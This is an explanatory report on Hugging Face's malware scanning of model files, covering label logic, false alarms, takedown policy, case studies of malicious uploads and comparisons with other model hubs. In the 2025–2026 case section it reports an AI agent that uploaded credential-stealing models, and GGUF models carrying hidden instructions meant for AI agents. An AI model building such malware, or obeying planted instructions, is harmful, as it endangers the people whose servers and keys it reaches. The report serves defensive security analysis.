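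VirusTotal's current role is less clear. In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation menu had pages for Protect AI and JFrog but none for VirusTotal. The lookup may still be running, however. A November 2025 draft of Hugging Face's announcement of a wider partnership with Google Cloud lists VirusTotal among the services that will help secure models, datasets and Spaces, the hub's hosted applications.

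All four companies describe their work for the hub as covering public models, files or repositories, so an organisation can't assume that any of them checks its private ones.

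## How do several scan results become one label?

A pickle on Hugging Face can have results from the import scan, ClamAV, Guardian, JFrog's scanner and VirusTotal, but a visitor sees only one label next to the file's name, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". Hugging Face's documentation doesn't explain how the hub combines the scanners' verdicts into that label. Digregorio and colleagues inferred from their test uploads that the label is the most severe verdict.

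### What a visitor sees

A repository's file list can carry two kinds of message, a warning about the whole repository and labels on individual files. In 2025, *testing-malicious-models*, a repository that a user had uploaded to Hugging Face for security research, displayed the warning "This model has 2 files scanned as unsafe" above the list, with a link to those files. Some of the files in the list also had their own labels.

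One of the two unsafe files was `eicar-test.txt`, which, judging by its name and size, is the harmless text file that antivirus makers use to check that a scanner works. The other was a pickle, `unsafe_model.pt`, shown with a list of its 27 imports. Nearly all are ordinary parts of PyTorch or the language model RoBERTa, but the list also includes `posix.system`, which on Linux and macOS is the same function as the `os.system` in the "hello world" file.

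A file's page has a panel that JFrog calls "File Security Scans", which shows each scanner's verdict. From the panel, a visitor can open a longer report by the company that gave a verdict. VirusTotal, for example, links to its public report on a file it has detected as unsafe. Someone who sees a repository warning may therefore have to open the file's page, then the panel, and then another company's website to find out why the file has a warning.

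The repository warning also has a milder form. One Hugging Face page shows the message "This model has 1 file scanned as suspicious", although the documentation mentions a message only for unsafe files. The hub's Spaces get the same kind of warning, as on Hugging Face's *44-eicar-street*. The warning doesn't always match the file labels. A copy of Hugging Face's *eicar-safe* has two files labelled "Unsafe" but no warning above them. The warning may have failed to load, but without it a visitor could have missed both labels in a long list of files.

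Some of the wording belongs to the hub and some to a particular scanner, and a few words do both jobs:

| Wording | Where it appears | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | File label; import scan | No scanner flagged the file, or the import scan found nothing to flag |
| Caution | Import scan | A warning milder than "unsafe" |
| Suspicious | File label; Guardian | The file might be able to do harm |
| Unsafe | File label; import scan; Guardian; JFrog | The most severe result |
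| No issue | ClamAV; Guardian; JFrog | The scanner reported no threat |
| Not a pickle | Import scan | The hub did not treat the file as a pickle |
| Not a model | JFrog | In the tests, JFrog did not support the format |
| Queued | JFrog, in the tests | The verdict is still missing |
| No word at all | File label | The hub has not given the file a label |

The documentation uses "ok" and "infected" for the badges, but the repository pages display "Safe" and "Unsafe". JFrog writes about models that Hugging Face marks "Dangerous", and warns its customers that some of these are harmless and that some malicious models are unmarked.

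### The most severe verdict wins

The rule is a maximum over an ordered scale. Let safe be 0, suspicious 1 and unsafe 2. If *n* scanners give a file the verdicts v₁ to vₙ, then

label = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

A verdict of "no issue" counts as 0. "Not a pickle" and "not a model" must also count as 0 to produce the labels that Digregorio and colleagues saw. "Caution" presumably falls between safe and unsafe, but Hugging Face's documentation doesn't rank it against "suspicious".

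ClamAV returned "no issue" for all eleven test files, seven of which were malicious. The import scan returned "not a pickle" for all eleven, wrongly in one case because of the file's extension. The labels therefore depended on Guardian and JFrog:

| Test file | Guardian | JFrog | File label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit that passes off a Python function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
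| Keras exploit that misuses the library's own functions | Suspicious | Queued | None |
| Malicious Lambda layer, older Keras format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, newer Keras format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle with the extension `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both Keras formats (two files) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
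| No Lambda layer, both Keras formats (two files) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Guardian and JFrog each flagged three of the seven malicious files. Only the pickle was on both lists, so together they flagged five, which is the best argument for the rule. Only Guardian caught the exploit in the top row, and only JFrog caught both malicious Lambda layers, one of which Guardian had marked "no issue".

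Guardian's broad definition for non-standard Keras layers produced the detection in the top row. That definition also matches harmless layers, so a hub that uses such definitions has to accept some false alarms.

For the harmless Lambda layers, the hub used JFrog's mistaken "unsafe" result instead of Guardian's milder "suspicious". Without JFrog, the label would have been "suspicious", which fairly describes a file that can run code but does nothing harmful.

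Taking the maximum also means that another verdict can raise the label but never lower it. JFrog promotes its scanner as a fix for false alarms, but if another scanner has already rated a harmless file "unsafe", a "no issue" from JFrog leaves the label unchanged. JFrog's verdict then helps only visitors who open the panel and see that the scanners disagree.

The rule also combines verdicts that mean different things. "Suspicious" from Guardian can mean that a file is able to run code on loading, while "unsafe" from JFrog is supposed to mean that the code is malicious. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of three open-source scanners by researchers at eBay, separates these two properties. It counts a warning on a harmless file as a false alarm, but adds that the warning can still be useful to someone whose policy is to avoid any file that could run code. If one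 label covers both properties, visitors can't tell from it which one the scanner found.

### How false alarms add up

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a hub has 100,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones. Each of its three scanners catches 60% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the scanners' mistakes are independent, so if one misjudges a file, the others are no more likely to misjudge it.

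Under the most-severe rule, the hub fails to flag a malicious file only if all three scanners miss it, which happens with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The probability that all three pass a harmless file, so that it gets no warning, is 0.98³, or about 94.1%. The table compares this rule with using one scanner and with a voting rule that flags a file only if at least two scanners do.

| Rule (invented numbers) | Malicious files caught, of 100 | Harmless files flagged, of 100,000 | Share of warnings that are right |
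|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 60 | 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Most severe of three | 94 | 5,881 | 1.6% |
| At least two of three | 65 | 118 | 35% |

With three scanners instead of one, the hub catches about 50% more malicious files but produces almost three times as many false alarms. Voting looks much better here because it catches slightly more malicious files than one scanner does and produces hardly any false alarms.

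Real scanners don't make independent mistakes, however, and this can make a voting rule unreliable. In the tests by Digregorio and colleagues, a rule that required two scanners to agree would have caught only one of the seven malicious files, the pickle. It would still have flagged both harmless Lambda files, because Guardian and JFrog both flagged them. The researchers chose their files to probe new weaknesses, so these counts are weak evidence about typical uploads. But they do show why voting suits scanners that check the same formats. The hub's scanners differ in coverage, and if only one understands a format, no other can confirm its warning.

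A similar comparison shows how much one strict scanner can affect a combined result. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on the 685 harmless pickle files that had no valid scan result on the hub. Of the files each scanner could process, ModelScan flagged none, picklescan flagged 22.8% and Fickling flagged 99.4%. A hub that used the worst of the three results as its label would have put a warning on at least 678 of the 685 files.

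Lan and colleagues tested the same kind of combination on 135 groups of artificial model files, 70 known to be malicious and 65 known to be harmless. Renamed copies of a file were placed in the same group. The scanner ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious groups, but also 60 of the harmless ones. When the researchers added ModelScan and Fickling and flagged a group if any of the three scanners did, the totals didn't change, because ModelAudit had already flagged every group that the other two flagged.

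One harsh scan result is enough to cause trouble for a repository's owner. In a forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, CIRCL, a computer-security response centre in Luxembourg, said it was "pretty sure" that an "unsafe" warning on one of its models was a false alarm, and asked how to report the mistake. The reply came from someone who didn't know the procedure either but suggested the email address on Hugging Face's page about pickle scanning.

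### Files that no scanner has examined

The two Skops exploits got the label "Safe" because the hub treated a scanner's lack of support for the format as a clean result. JFrog returned "not a model", which at least suggests that it didn't check the file. Guardian has no definitions for Skops threats, but it returned "no issue", the same wording it uses for files it has checked. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. Both exploits used flaws in the library that version 0.12.0 has since fixed.

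Digregorio and colleagues argue that such files need a more neutral result which tells users that the scanner doesn't support the format. A hub could add "not examined" as a separate value and choose the label in this order:

1. If any scanner has flagged the file, show the most severe warning, even if other scans are unfinished.
2. If no scanner has flagged it and at least one suitable scanner has finished, show "no issue found".
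3. Otherwise, show "not examined".

A scanner is suitable if it looks for attacks in the file's own format. Without this condition, the new value would never have appeared in the tests, because ClamAV returned "no issue" for every file. The hub would need a list of supported formats from each company, since it can't tell from Guardian's "no issue" whether Guardian checks for attacks in that format. Published lists may also be incomplete. JFrog's documentation doesn't list the `.keras` extension, although JFrog flagged Lambda layers in `.keras` files during the tests.

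These steps would change three of the eleven labels. Both Skops exploits would go from "safe" to "not examined", and the Keras exploit that never got a label would become "suspicious" as soon as Guardian returned its verdict. JFrog's scan of that file stayed in the queue even after the researchers uploaded it again, and the hub displayed no label while it waited. The hub could have shown a warning without JFrog's result, because another verdict can't lower the maximum. A "safe" label does have to wait for every scan, because any remaining verdict could overturn it.

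The other eight labels would keep their meaning, including the mistaken "unsafe" on the two harmless Lambda files. The steps can also produce a misleading label when a scanner doesn't finish. If Guardian had not finished scanning the exploit in the top row of the test table, the label would have been "no issue found", because JFrog's "no issue" would have been the only verdict from a suitable scanner. A hub could show how many suitable scanners had finished, for example "no issue found by 1 of 2", so that visitors could tell a full check from a partial one.

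### Why a failed scan must not count as clean

Lan and colleagues measured how much a hub could miss by ignoring failed scans. ModelScan reached a definite result for only 67 of the 135 groups of files with a known answer. It classified all 67 correctly, flagging 22 malicious groups and passing 45 harmless ones. The usual measures of accuracy leave out unfinished scans, so ModelScan gets a perfect score on them.

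The unfinished scans covered 48 malicious groups and 20 harmless ones. If a hub used only ModelScan and counted every unfinished scan as clean, it would show 113 groups as clean, of which 48 (42%) would be malicious. That counting rule alone would lower the scanner's share of attacks caught from 100% to 31%.

These percentages don't carry over to Hugging Face, because the researchers built the files themselves and the hub uses other scanners, but how failed scans are counted matters there too. A scan can fail because of the attack itself, for example when the file is packed in an unusual way, so failed scans may include a larger share of malicious files than successful ones. In the study, 71% of the unfinished groups with a known answer were malicious, compared with 33% of the finished ones. Counting failures as clean would also help attackers who make files that scanners can't process.

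A second scanner can help if it works where the first one fails. ModelAudit and Fickling both flagged all 48 malicious groups that ModelScan couldn't finish, and Lan and colleagues present this as the main benefit of running several tools. But ModelAudit also flagged all 20 harmless groups that ModelScan couldn't finish, so its warnings didn't help separate malicious files from harmless ones in these cases.

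Several scanners can also fail on the same file. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan and Fickling also failed on all seven of the specially packed attack files that picklescan couldn't scan. If a hub ran all three scanners and counted failures as clean, it would label all seven files "safe", and the scanners would appear to agree.

To keep failures apart, Lan and colleagues record six possible outcomes for a scan:

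- the scanner found a threat
- the scanner finished and found none
- the scanner doesn't support the format
- the scan ended without a definite result
- the scanner crashed or gave unreadable output
- the scanner reported something unrelated to security

A visitor doesn't need all six, but a hub needs them to decide whether to repeat a scan, try another tool or tell the visitor that no tool exists.

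Parts of the existing system already distinguish a missing result from a clean one. Picklescan returns exit code 2 when a scan fails. Protect AI's web report *hf-internal-testing / unsafe-model* lists four versions of a repository and marks three of them "Never scanned". Organisations can also set stricter rules for themselves. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes a rule for customers who download models through Cloudsmith's servers. It rejects any model that Hugging Face's own scan didn't mark "SAFE". This blocks files with no result as well as flagged ones, but it would still let a file through if the hub had wrongly marked it safe without examining it, as happened with the Skops exploits.

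On the hub's own pages, an unexamined file may have no label. Six of the nine files in *testing-malicious-models* had none nine days after their upload, although Hugging Face's documentation says that a malware scan takes up to a few minutes. One of the six was a pickle for which the hub listed all three imports, each common in PyTorch files. Its import scan had evidently finished, so the hub may have been waiting for another scanner, as it did with the Keras exploit. The repository warning counted the two unsafe files and didn't mention the six without a label.

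Displaying "not examined" has drawbacks too. A prominent notice on each of the 685 harmless pickles that Qin and colleagues checked could have worried people for no reason. Hubs would also have to leave the notice off files such as description pages, which a model scanner doesn't need to open. A neutral grey mark on model files alone would probably be enough to inform people accurately without suggesting that anyone had found a threat.

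### Have the labels changed since the tests?

The wording has changed before. In 2024, Hugging Face's 31-byte pickle *42-eicar-street / supposedly_safe.pkl* was marked "No virus". A file with the same name and size in *eicar-safe* was later labelled "Safe". "No virus" described the result of one kind of scan. Digregorio and colleagues object to "Safe" because it is a judgement on the whole file, which a scan can't really support.

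Hugging Face's repository warning has improved. An older version listed a model's 10 files "that have been marked as unsafe" under the same name, `random_states_0.pkl`, with nothing to tell them apart. The newer wording, "scanned as unsafe", also makes it clearer that the judgement comes from a scan.

The clearest addition since the 2025 tests is VirusTotal's verdict, which the researchers' results don't include. It probably wouldn't have helped with the Skops exploits, because VirusTotal can only report on files it already has on record. Cisco's work on ClamAV targets pickle and PyTorch files, so it wouldn't obviously help with Skops either.

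The label "caution" appears in the 2026 data from Qin and colleagues but not in the 2025 test results. The import scan produces this label, and it didn't recognise any of the eleven files in the 2025 tests as a pickle, so it couldn't have labelled any of them "caution". The label's absence therefore doesn't show that the hub introduced it after those tests.

Hugging Face's description of the badges was the same in July 2026 as in 2025, and it still lists three possible meanings for a missing badge. JFrog's list of supported formats still doesn't include Skops. No one seems to have published a repeat of the tests, so the hub may have changed how it treats unsupported formats without announcing it. Until someone repeats them, "Safe" on an unusual format is best read as meaning that no scanner reported a problem, possibly because none could read the file.

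## Is a flagged file blocked, removed or still available?

A flagged file on Hugging Face normally stays online, and anyone can still download it. The scans only produce labels and warnings. Hugging Face's staff can cut off access, usually after someone outside the company has reported the repository.

### What an "unsafe" result sets off

In its July 2026 documentation, Hugging Face says that visitors see a warning about an unsafe file. It advises the repository's owner to remove the file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". The documentation mentions no scan result that stops an upload or a download. The scanners couldn't stop an upload, because they start only after the commit.

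Hugging Face marked a 485 MB pickle in a student's recommender system as unsafe. The student, Harsh12, asked in the forum thread *About unsafe file on hugging face* whether this could lead to the loss of the account. Another user replied that the mark was just a warning to visitors and the owner. The student then asked whether Hugging Face would remove the file automatically, since the app, a university project, would stop working without it. The documentation does not provide for automatic removal.

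The 21 "unsafe" files that Qin and colleagues inspected were still available too, and some flagged files are online on purpose. The repository `mcpotato/42-eicar-street` belongs to a Hugging Face employee. Hugging Face's documentation links to it as the example of an infected file, and the page on JFrog's scanner shows a report on one of its files, `danger.dat`. The repository lets people see what a warning looks like, which they couldn't do if the hub deleted every file its scanners flagged. Flagged files from users outside the company can stay up too. The repository *testing-malicious-models* still had two unsafe files nine days after their upload.

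If an owner follows the advice by deleting the file in a new commit, the file stays in the version history. The repository warning probably disappears anyway, since Hugging Face says the repository will appear safe again.

### Who can disable a repository

Apart from the owner, only Hugging Face can take a repository offline. After receiving and reviewing a report, its staff can ask the owner for changes, lower the content's ranking, label it as not suitable for all audiences, remove it or disable access to it, restrict interactions, or suspend or close the account. These options are listed in a clause of Hugging Face's content policy, reproduced in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The clause doesn't mention scan results.

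Hugging Face's content policy dates from 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows no change up to the last capture in October 2026. Owners who disagree with a decision can complain to Hugging Face by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also allow the company to remove content without a report, at its sole discretion, if it has a concern. A moderator could therefore disable a repository because of a scan result, but no published rule requires it. Under the same terms, users download files at their own risk.

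Anyone can report a repository from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the person chooses a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and writes a description, and the hub then opens a public discussion. There is no category for malware. Anyone who checks the discussions, including the attacker, can read the accusation before the staff decide. Security companies tend to write to Hugging Face's security team instead.

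Disabling a repository can leave its page in place. Hugging Face's *azharmobinok/image2text*, for example, still has its name, tabs and discussions, along with the message "Access to this model has been disabled". Below it is a short reason, "Gated model without any content". (A gated model is one that people can download only after they accept its owner's conditions.)

The staff also have wide discretion. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had taken down a language model that its maker advertised for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed online, including others by the same maker, and the company didn't answer questions about the difference. Although these decisions concern what people might do with a model, not malware that attacks the person who loads it, they suggest that owners and users can't predict a takedown from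 the written policy alone.

### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

Published accounts of malicious repositories show what happens when a report does arrive.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two PyTorch models that would open a reverse shell. Their makers had compressed them in an unusual format, which is probably why picklescan didn't flag them. Hugging Face removed both models and changed picklescan so it could identify threats in damaged pickles.

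*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a smaller case from March 2026. The repository `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` was presented as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models, but contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell.

In May an unknown attacker copied OpenAI's description of its Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added instructions to run an extra program. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the program installed software that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The attacker's repository reached the top of the hub's list of trending models.

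The largest campaign by number of repositories also used the Qwen2 name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the company Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. They targeted owners of servers with graphics cards and relied on users turning on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

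On 24 November 2026 an AI agent uploaded models to Hugging Face that steal passwords and keys from servers. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by JFrog, found no sign of real victims. The malware sent what it stole to other repositories on the same account, so disabling all 13 repositories also stopped the attacker from collecting data there.

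Three days later, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported the results of a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories, done for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF format. Two, from the account Mir2k, had a Windows trojan (a harmful program that gives an attacker remote control) attached to the end of the file. The other three, from the account timdedid, contained hidden instructions for AI agents.

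| Case | Upload | Scan result | Report | Removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two PyTorch models | Not given | Not flagged as unsafe | 20 January 2025 | Within 24 hours | Not given |
| `lqc_model` | About 27 March 2026 | "No issue" or queued | Found on 30 March | Removed, date not given | 108 |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Not given | Not given | Found on 7 May 2026 | By 8 May | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated |
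| 31 fake Qwen2 repositories | From September 2026 | Threat not detected | Date not given | Accounts removed, but new repositories followed | Over 32,000, of which 28,412 for one model |
| 13 repositories from an AI agent | 24 November 2026 | No warning on the second model | Published on 24 November | Same day | Not given |
| Five GGUF models (Malspark) | 21 to 24 November 2026 | No alert in tests of the live files | Published on 27 November | By 28 November | 2,428 by 27 November |

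Where the dates are known, Hugging Face acted within about a day of the report or publication. Most of the exposure came before anyone noticed the files. The first of the Malspark models was online for about six days, and the fake Qwen2 campaign ran for weeks.

None of the known scan results in the table is a warning, so a rule that blocked every flagged file would not have stopped these attacks. However, the table is a biased sample, because security companies publish what scanners miss, and a malicious file correctly labeled "unsafe" is rarely reported. It is unknown how many correctly labeled files stay online, or for how long.

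Removing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who can open new ones. A few days after Hugging Face removed the first fake Qwen2 accounts, another 19 repositories appeared. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a different account with nearly the same program as the fake Privacy Filter. That account had uploaded all six on 24 April, about two weeks before HiddenLayer found the main repository.

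### When did the Malspark models go offline?

Accounts of the five GGUF models seem to conflict. Düzgün listed all five as still online on 27 November, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) repeated this on 2 December. But Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled the models for breaching its content policy. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed this on 29 November by querying the hub's API.

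The accounts agree when each is dated correctly. Hugging Face disabled the models after Düzgün's check on 27 November and before Faisal's article the next day. ThreatRoundup's later article attributes "still online" to Düzgün and dates it to 27 November, so it isn't evidence that the models were available in December.

Faisal cites a check on 28 November that counted 2,807 downloads, 379 more than Düzgün's earlier figure. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers who wanted to study the files.

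Both totals are Hugging Face download counts, not numbers of people or victims, despite the title of Düzgün's report. Loading one of these models doesn't infect a computer. The trojan in the Mir2k attack starts only if the user follows the model's instruction to run a command. The timdedid attack works only if an AI agent follows the model's hidden instructions and has permission to run commands. The number of infected computers is unknown.

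KIberblick also reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. The July 2026 version of the documentation said that every file was scanned, so Hugging Face has probably changed either the rule or its description since then. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 GB even at four bits each, so the hub's antivirus may never have examined the file. A hub that acts only on flagged files will not block or remove such a file.

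### Copies that a takedown doesn't reach

A takedown on one hub doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The account timdedid had also published its model on Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the original, KIberblick found the Ollama copy still available, with 173 downloads and a hash that matched the malicious file. In the fake Qwen2 campaign, the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the attacker's accounts as well, but a copy of the most popular model was still available on Hugging Face from another account when Antipov wrote about it.

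Files also remain on the disks of people who downloaded them. Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with the trojan inside but with a clean chat template, the small program that prepares a conversation for the model. On 26 November, the account added an instruction to run a command. Copies downloaded before then contain the trojan but not the instruction that prompts the user to start it.

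KIberblick advises readers to search their computers, servers and internal model stores for the five models, which the hub can't do for them. It advises checking hashes as well as names because someone may have renamed a file. It also advises companies not to delete anything until they know whether they need it as evidence.

### The case for leaving flagged files up

False alarms are the main reason not to block flagged files. In the invented example of three scanners, a hub that blocked every flagged file would block about 63 harmless files for every malicious one. If it blocked only files flagged by at least two scanners, it would block about two harmless files for every malicious one, but it would miss more attacks.

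Supporters of blocking can reply that the hub doesn't have to treat every warning alike. It could block only files whose scan results are supposed to mean actual malicious code, and let owners appeal. Files marked only "suspicious" or "caution" would not be blocked. Harmless files still could be, because JFrog's scanner described a do-nothing Lambda layer as malicious.

Researchers also need malicious samples. Digregorio and colleagues could test the hub's labels only because Hugging Face let them upload malicious files. Some of the models in news reports may also be researchers' samples. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a DeepLearning.AI article, covers models that JFrog reported in 2024. Many of them, including goober2, apparently came from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers may have made them.

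Researchers can share samples without offering them to everyone, and an attacker can call any file a sample. Hugging Face doesn't seem to accept research as a general excuse. ReversingLabs thought the two models it found looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on particular people. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* also reported this judgement. Hugging Face removed both models anyway. That seems right because, unlike a test file that only triggers scanners, they would have connected a user's computer to a stranger's.

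The third reason is that old models still work and other software depends on them. The student's app would have failed without its pickle file, and a company could have the same problem with a program that nobody has touched for years. Hugging Face can't count on owners to replace their pickle files, since most ignored its conversion tool's proposals. A hub that wanted to block old files would have to give notice first and offer a safe replacement itself.

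ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face sees three options for pickle: ban it, do nothing, or look for a middle ground with security checks. Hugging Face has chosen the middle ground. A ban would be simple, but it would cut off popular models that exist only as pickles. It also wouldn't have prevented the fake Qwen2 campaign or the Malspark models, which didn't need pickle.

### The case for blocking them

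Unlike a warning, a block at the hub would also stop programs that download files without anyone opening the repository page. Defenders of the current system can argue that organisations could install a download gateway and choose their own rules. A gateway helps companies with a security team, but not individual users such as students.

Another argument for blocking files early is that a hub can't take back a file once someone has downloaded it. The fake Qwen2 model had 28,412 downloads before it was removed, though many may have come from automated systems. But a hub can only block a file early if it detects the problem early, and the Protect AI and JFrog scanners found nothing wrong with this model's Python code.

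Blocking looks much better for files that a person has already confirmed as malicious. Hugging Face could record their hashes and block exact copies in new uploads and existing repositories. The three timdedid models were identical, so confirming one would have been enough to block all three. If Ollama had used the same list, it could have blocked its copy too. Hugging Face should still block exact copies even though an attacker could get around the list by changing one byte. False alarms would be rare because a person would have checked the original, and the hub could exempt known test files.

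### Between a warning and a block

A hub could ask users to confirm before they download a flagged file. Hugging Face already lets model owners set up something similar, and one of the models that Stokel-Walker found is available only to users who accept its conditions. For flagged files, the hub would set the condition instead of the owner, and the confirmation message could include the scanner's name and what it found.

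A program can't click through a message, so its author would have to confirm in advance, for instance with a setting in the code. This safeguard can fail, as it did in the fake Qwen2 campaign, where the attack depended on users turning on `trust_remote_code`, which permits a stranger's code to run, and some did. Confirmation would work better if it applied to only one version of one file, so that a setting copied from a tutorial couldn't approve everything.

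When attackers use GitHub, the code-hosting site, to distribute malware, GitHub usually puts the files behind a login and disables access only as a last resort. It contacts the project's owners, keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and allows appeals. Requiring a login on a model hub would break programs that download anonymously, but it would also let the hub record which accounts downloaded a file and contact them if the file turned out to be malicious.

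Hugging Face could also make doubtful repositories less visible. Its content policy already allows staff to lower a repository's ranking after a report. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list with 667 likes, nearly all from accounts with names that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face could require a person to check each new repository before it appears near the top of that list. Staff would have only a few to check each day, and the requirement wouldn't block access to any files.

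Under a quarantine, a hub would hold back each new file until the scans finish. Hugging Face estimates that its antivirus scan takes a few minutes, a delay most owners could tolerate. But JFrog scans every few hours, and one of the test files from Digregorio and colleagues stayed in its queue even after a second upload. A hub would therefore need a time limit, and would have to decide whether to release a file still unscanned by then with a notice or keep holding it.

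The quarantine would have to cover every commit, because Mir2k changed its chat templates days after the first upload. The hub could keep serving the previous version while it scanned the new one, so only a first upload would be unavailable during the scan.

Quarantine might have delayed `lqc_model`, which still had scans in the queue after three days. It probably wouldn't have stopped the Malspark models, because the hub would have released them once the scanners finished and found nothing.

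## What do other model hubs do?

Most other open hubs don't document any scanning of uploaded models, but two hubs for image-generation models do. Civitai publishes scan results for each file, and the much smaller Arc en Ciel won't release a file without a clean result. Microsoft selects the models in its catalogue, so it can check them before anyone downloads them, but it doesn't run its malware scan on all of them.

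### Five hubs and their documentation

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compares Hugging Face with four other hubs: ModelScope and OpenCSG, which are Chinese; PyTorch Hub, which belongs to the PyTorch library; and OpenMMLab, a project that publishes computer-vision models. The researchers started with 15 hubs and kept those that are public, let a researcher retrieve information about every model, work with common loading functions and allow a model to bring its own Python code. The five don't include Kaggle, Civitai or Ollama.

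The researchers read each hub's documentation, security advisories and policy statements. Where source code was public, they checked whether it enforced the documented safeguards. They recorded whose uploads each hub accepts, what it scans, what it tells users and whether it isolates a model's code when that code runs. The results describe the hubs as of October 2025.

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face had automated scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution themselves before accepting it, and the other three hubs documented neither scanning nor review. None of the five had a comprehensive way to isolate custom code.

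The other hubs gave users few warnings. ModelScope warned about custom code, but only after the user had downloaded the model. PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository. OpenCSG had community guidelines but no documented warnings. The ModelScope and PyTorch Hub messages were about custom code in general, so users would see the same text for a malicious model as for a harmless one.

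Any of these hubs could be running a scan that it doesn't mention. The researchers compared documentation and code but, unlike Digregorio and colleagues in their work on Hugging Face, didn't upload test files, so they would have missed a scan that runs only on a hub's servers. An unpublished scan could still protect people if the hub used it to remove files. ModelScope did remove the accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models, but that followed a security company's investigation.

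### Kaggle's isolated notebooks

Digregorio and colleagues compared a different set of five hubs, which they chose for their popularity in a 2022 survey of machine-learning practitioners. They too found documented scanning only on Hugging Face. The other hubs included Kaggle Models, the model hub of Google's data-science site, which accepts public uploads; TensorFlow Hub, which moved its models to Kaggle in 2023; and Keras Hub, a collection of ready-made Keras models.

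Kaggle relies mainly on isolation. Many of its users run models in Kaggle notebooks, which are programming environments on the company's servers. A malicious pickle that runs there can't read the documents on the user's own computer, but it could still reach whatever the user has put in the notebook, such as a dataset or an access key. Isolation doesn't protect someone who downloads the file and loads it on their own computer, and Kaggle gives that person less information about the file than Hugging Face would.

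### Hubs where every model brings its own code

PyTorch Hub loads models from their authors' GitHub repositories instead of storing them itself. Each repository has a Python file called `hubconf.py`. When a user calls `torch.hub.load`, the function downloads the repository and runs that file. PyTorch's developers maintain an official list of models, and authors have to submit a request to add one. But the function also accepts public repositories that aren't on the list.

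All 26 repositories that Siddiq and colleagues found on PyTorch Hub contain custom code, as do all 16 on OpenMMLab. The share is much lower on the three larger hubs, at 1.7% on Hugging Face, 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.6% on ModelScope.

Copying Hugging Face's scanners wouldn't make PyTorch Hub much safer. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the roughly 46,000 repositories with custom code from all five hubs. The tools reported nothing in the Python code that can run when a model loads. There may have been nothing malicious to find, but the researchers also point out that these tools mainly examine saved model files, so a clean result is weak evidence that a file like `hubconf.py` is safe.

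OpenMMLab's reviewers can read such code. When the researchers ran Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure habits in Python programs, it reported issues in 12 of the 16 repositories. However, 86% of the findings were `assert` statements, a common and usually low-risk way of checking a condition. The count doesn't show that the reviewers let anything malicious through. Human review is practical for 16 repositories but not for a hub the size of Hugging Face.

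### Civitai and Arc en Ciel

On Civitai, people share models that generate images. Each file's record has separate results for a pickle scan and a virus scan, according to *Model versions*, a page in Civitai's developer documentation. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* describes an operation that runs ClamAV on a model file, so ClamAV is probably the virus scanner. Civitai doesn't name the pickle scanner there.

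pub.dev's *CivitaFile class*, which documents an independent developer's software for using Civitai, lists four possible results for each scan: "Pending", "Success", "Danger" and "Error". Programs can therefore tell a failed scan from an unfinished one, which they can't do from a missing badge on Hugging Face. "Success" seems to mean only that the scan raised no alarm, whatever the file's format. In Civitai's own example, a safetensors file has "Success" for its pickle scan, although a safetensors file shouldn't contain a pickle.

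Civitai's moderators can archive a model, which removes its files and download link from the record, or take it down, which also removes its pictures. The documentation doesn't connect either step to a scan result, so it's unclear whether a "Danger" result blocks a download automatically, leads to a moderator's review or only produces a warning.

Arc en Ciel lets users download a file only if its status is "clean", according to its *Model Safety & Download Verification*, updated in October 2026. Files that are waiting for a scan, have failed one or look risky stay blocked. The block is similar to the quarantine that Hugging Face could use for new uploads, but has no time limit.

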